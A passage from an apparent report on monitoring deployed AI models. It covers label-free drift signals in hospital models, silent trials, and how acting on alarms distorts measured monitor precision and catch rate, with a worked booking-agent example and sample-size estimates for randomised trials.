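Kopanitsa's study retrospectively analysed records from real deployments. The label-free signals were operational: the share of missing inputs, delays in the data and changes in which inputs were available. A larger share of missing inputs was associated with a lower calibration slope in all four systems (standardised coefficients of −0.21 to −0.42), while changes in patient demographics had little association with it (−0.03 to −0.06). The pooled analysis adjusted for time since deployment, which matters because missing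 inputs and calibration errors both grew over the months. The signals changed before or as calibration worsened, so they did not always give advance warning. The study reports associations and did not test an alarm with a threshold fixed in advance.

Two other studies tested monitors on patient data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its label-free monitor detected changes in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. This result supports updating the model after an alarm, but it does not show how many alarms were unnecessary. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble of models to rate how far to trust each answer a separate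 brain-haemorrhage detector gave on 2,919 scans. Their method needs no access to the detector's internals.

Hospitals run silent trials of the clinical models themselves. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines these as prospective tests in the intended setting that do not affect care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found researchers run these trials in very different ways, with no clear guidelines.

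- *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial with 1,052 admissions. The model predicted each child's length of stay on admission, and the researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and later compared them with the actual stays.
- *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month trial on 884 clinical notes. Performance was lower than in retrospective tests, which the researchers attribute to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. The system's grading of side effects matched human review in 62% of notes.

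Neither trial tested a failure monitor, but the same design would work for one. Researchers could store a monitor's score with each hidden prediction, then use the same outcomes to check whether high scores went with errors. A batch monitor should also detect a fall in performance like the one in the second trial.

### When an alarm prevents the failure

Once people act on alarms, the outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the alarms. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a model whose alerts trigger action as part of an intervention.

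Suppose that 50 of 1,000 booking runs would fail if nobody intervened. The monitor flags 40 of them, along with 60 runs that would succeed, so its precision is 40% and its catch rate 80%. Staff check every flagged run and prevent 30 of the 40 failures. The records now contain 10 failures among the 100 flagged runs, plus the 10 failures that the monitor missed. Precision therefore appears to be 10% and the catch rate 50%, and both figures would drop further if staff prevented more failures.

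Acting on alerts can also inflate their measured accuracy. Kopanitsa's System B shows sepsis alerts to staff, and those alerts are checked against doctors' diagnoses of sepsis. If an alert leads a doctor to order tests and record a case that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the alert counts as correct partly because the doctor saw it.

One remedy is to ignore a random share of alarms. If staff ignore a random 20 of the 100 alarms, about 8 of those 20 runs will fail, which recovers the true precision of 40%. At that rate, an estimated 40 of the 100 flagged runs would fail without a response. Adding the 10 missed failures brings the total to 50, which gives the true catch rate of 80%. With only 20 ignored alarms, however, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 22% to 61%. Ignoring alarms is also unacceptable where a failure could injure someone.

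Delaying the response to a flag can let staff observe the outcome at less risk. A flagged booking agent could finish its work on a copy of the database, and staff could check the copy before applying the change. They would then know whether the run had failed even if they rejected the change. A robot's movements can't be tried on a copy in this way. A short delay would reveal only the failures that occur during it, and would use up some of the lead time.

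A randomised trial measures whether the alarms and the response together reduce failures. The operator shows alarms in a random half of runs, hides them in the other half, and compares failures across all runs in each group, including those without an alarm. The runs with hidden alarms also show what happens after an alarm when nobody responds to it. *AI as an intervention* recommends preparing for such trials with silent trials, in which alarms are recorded but not shown, and with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past records to estimate how a different way of making decisions would have performed.

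In the booking example, the response cuts the failure rate from 5% to 2%. A trial would need about 590 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both failure rates were ten times lower, it would need about 6,100 in each group.
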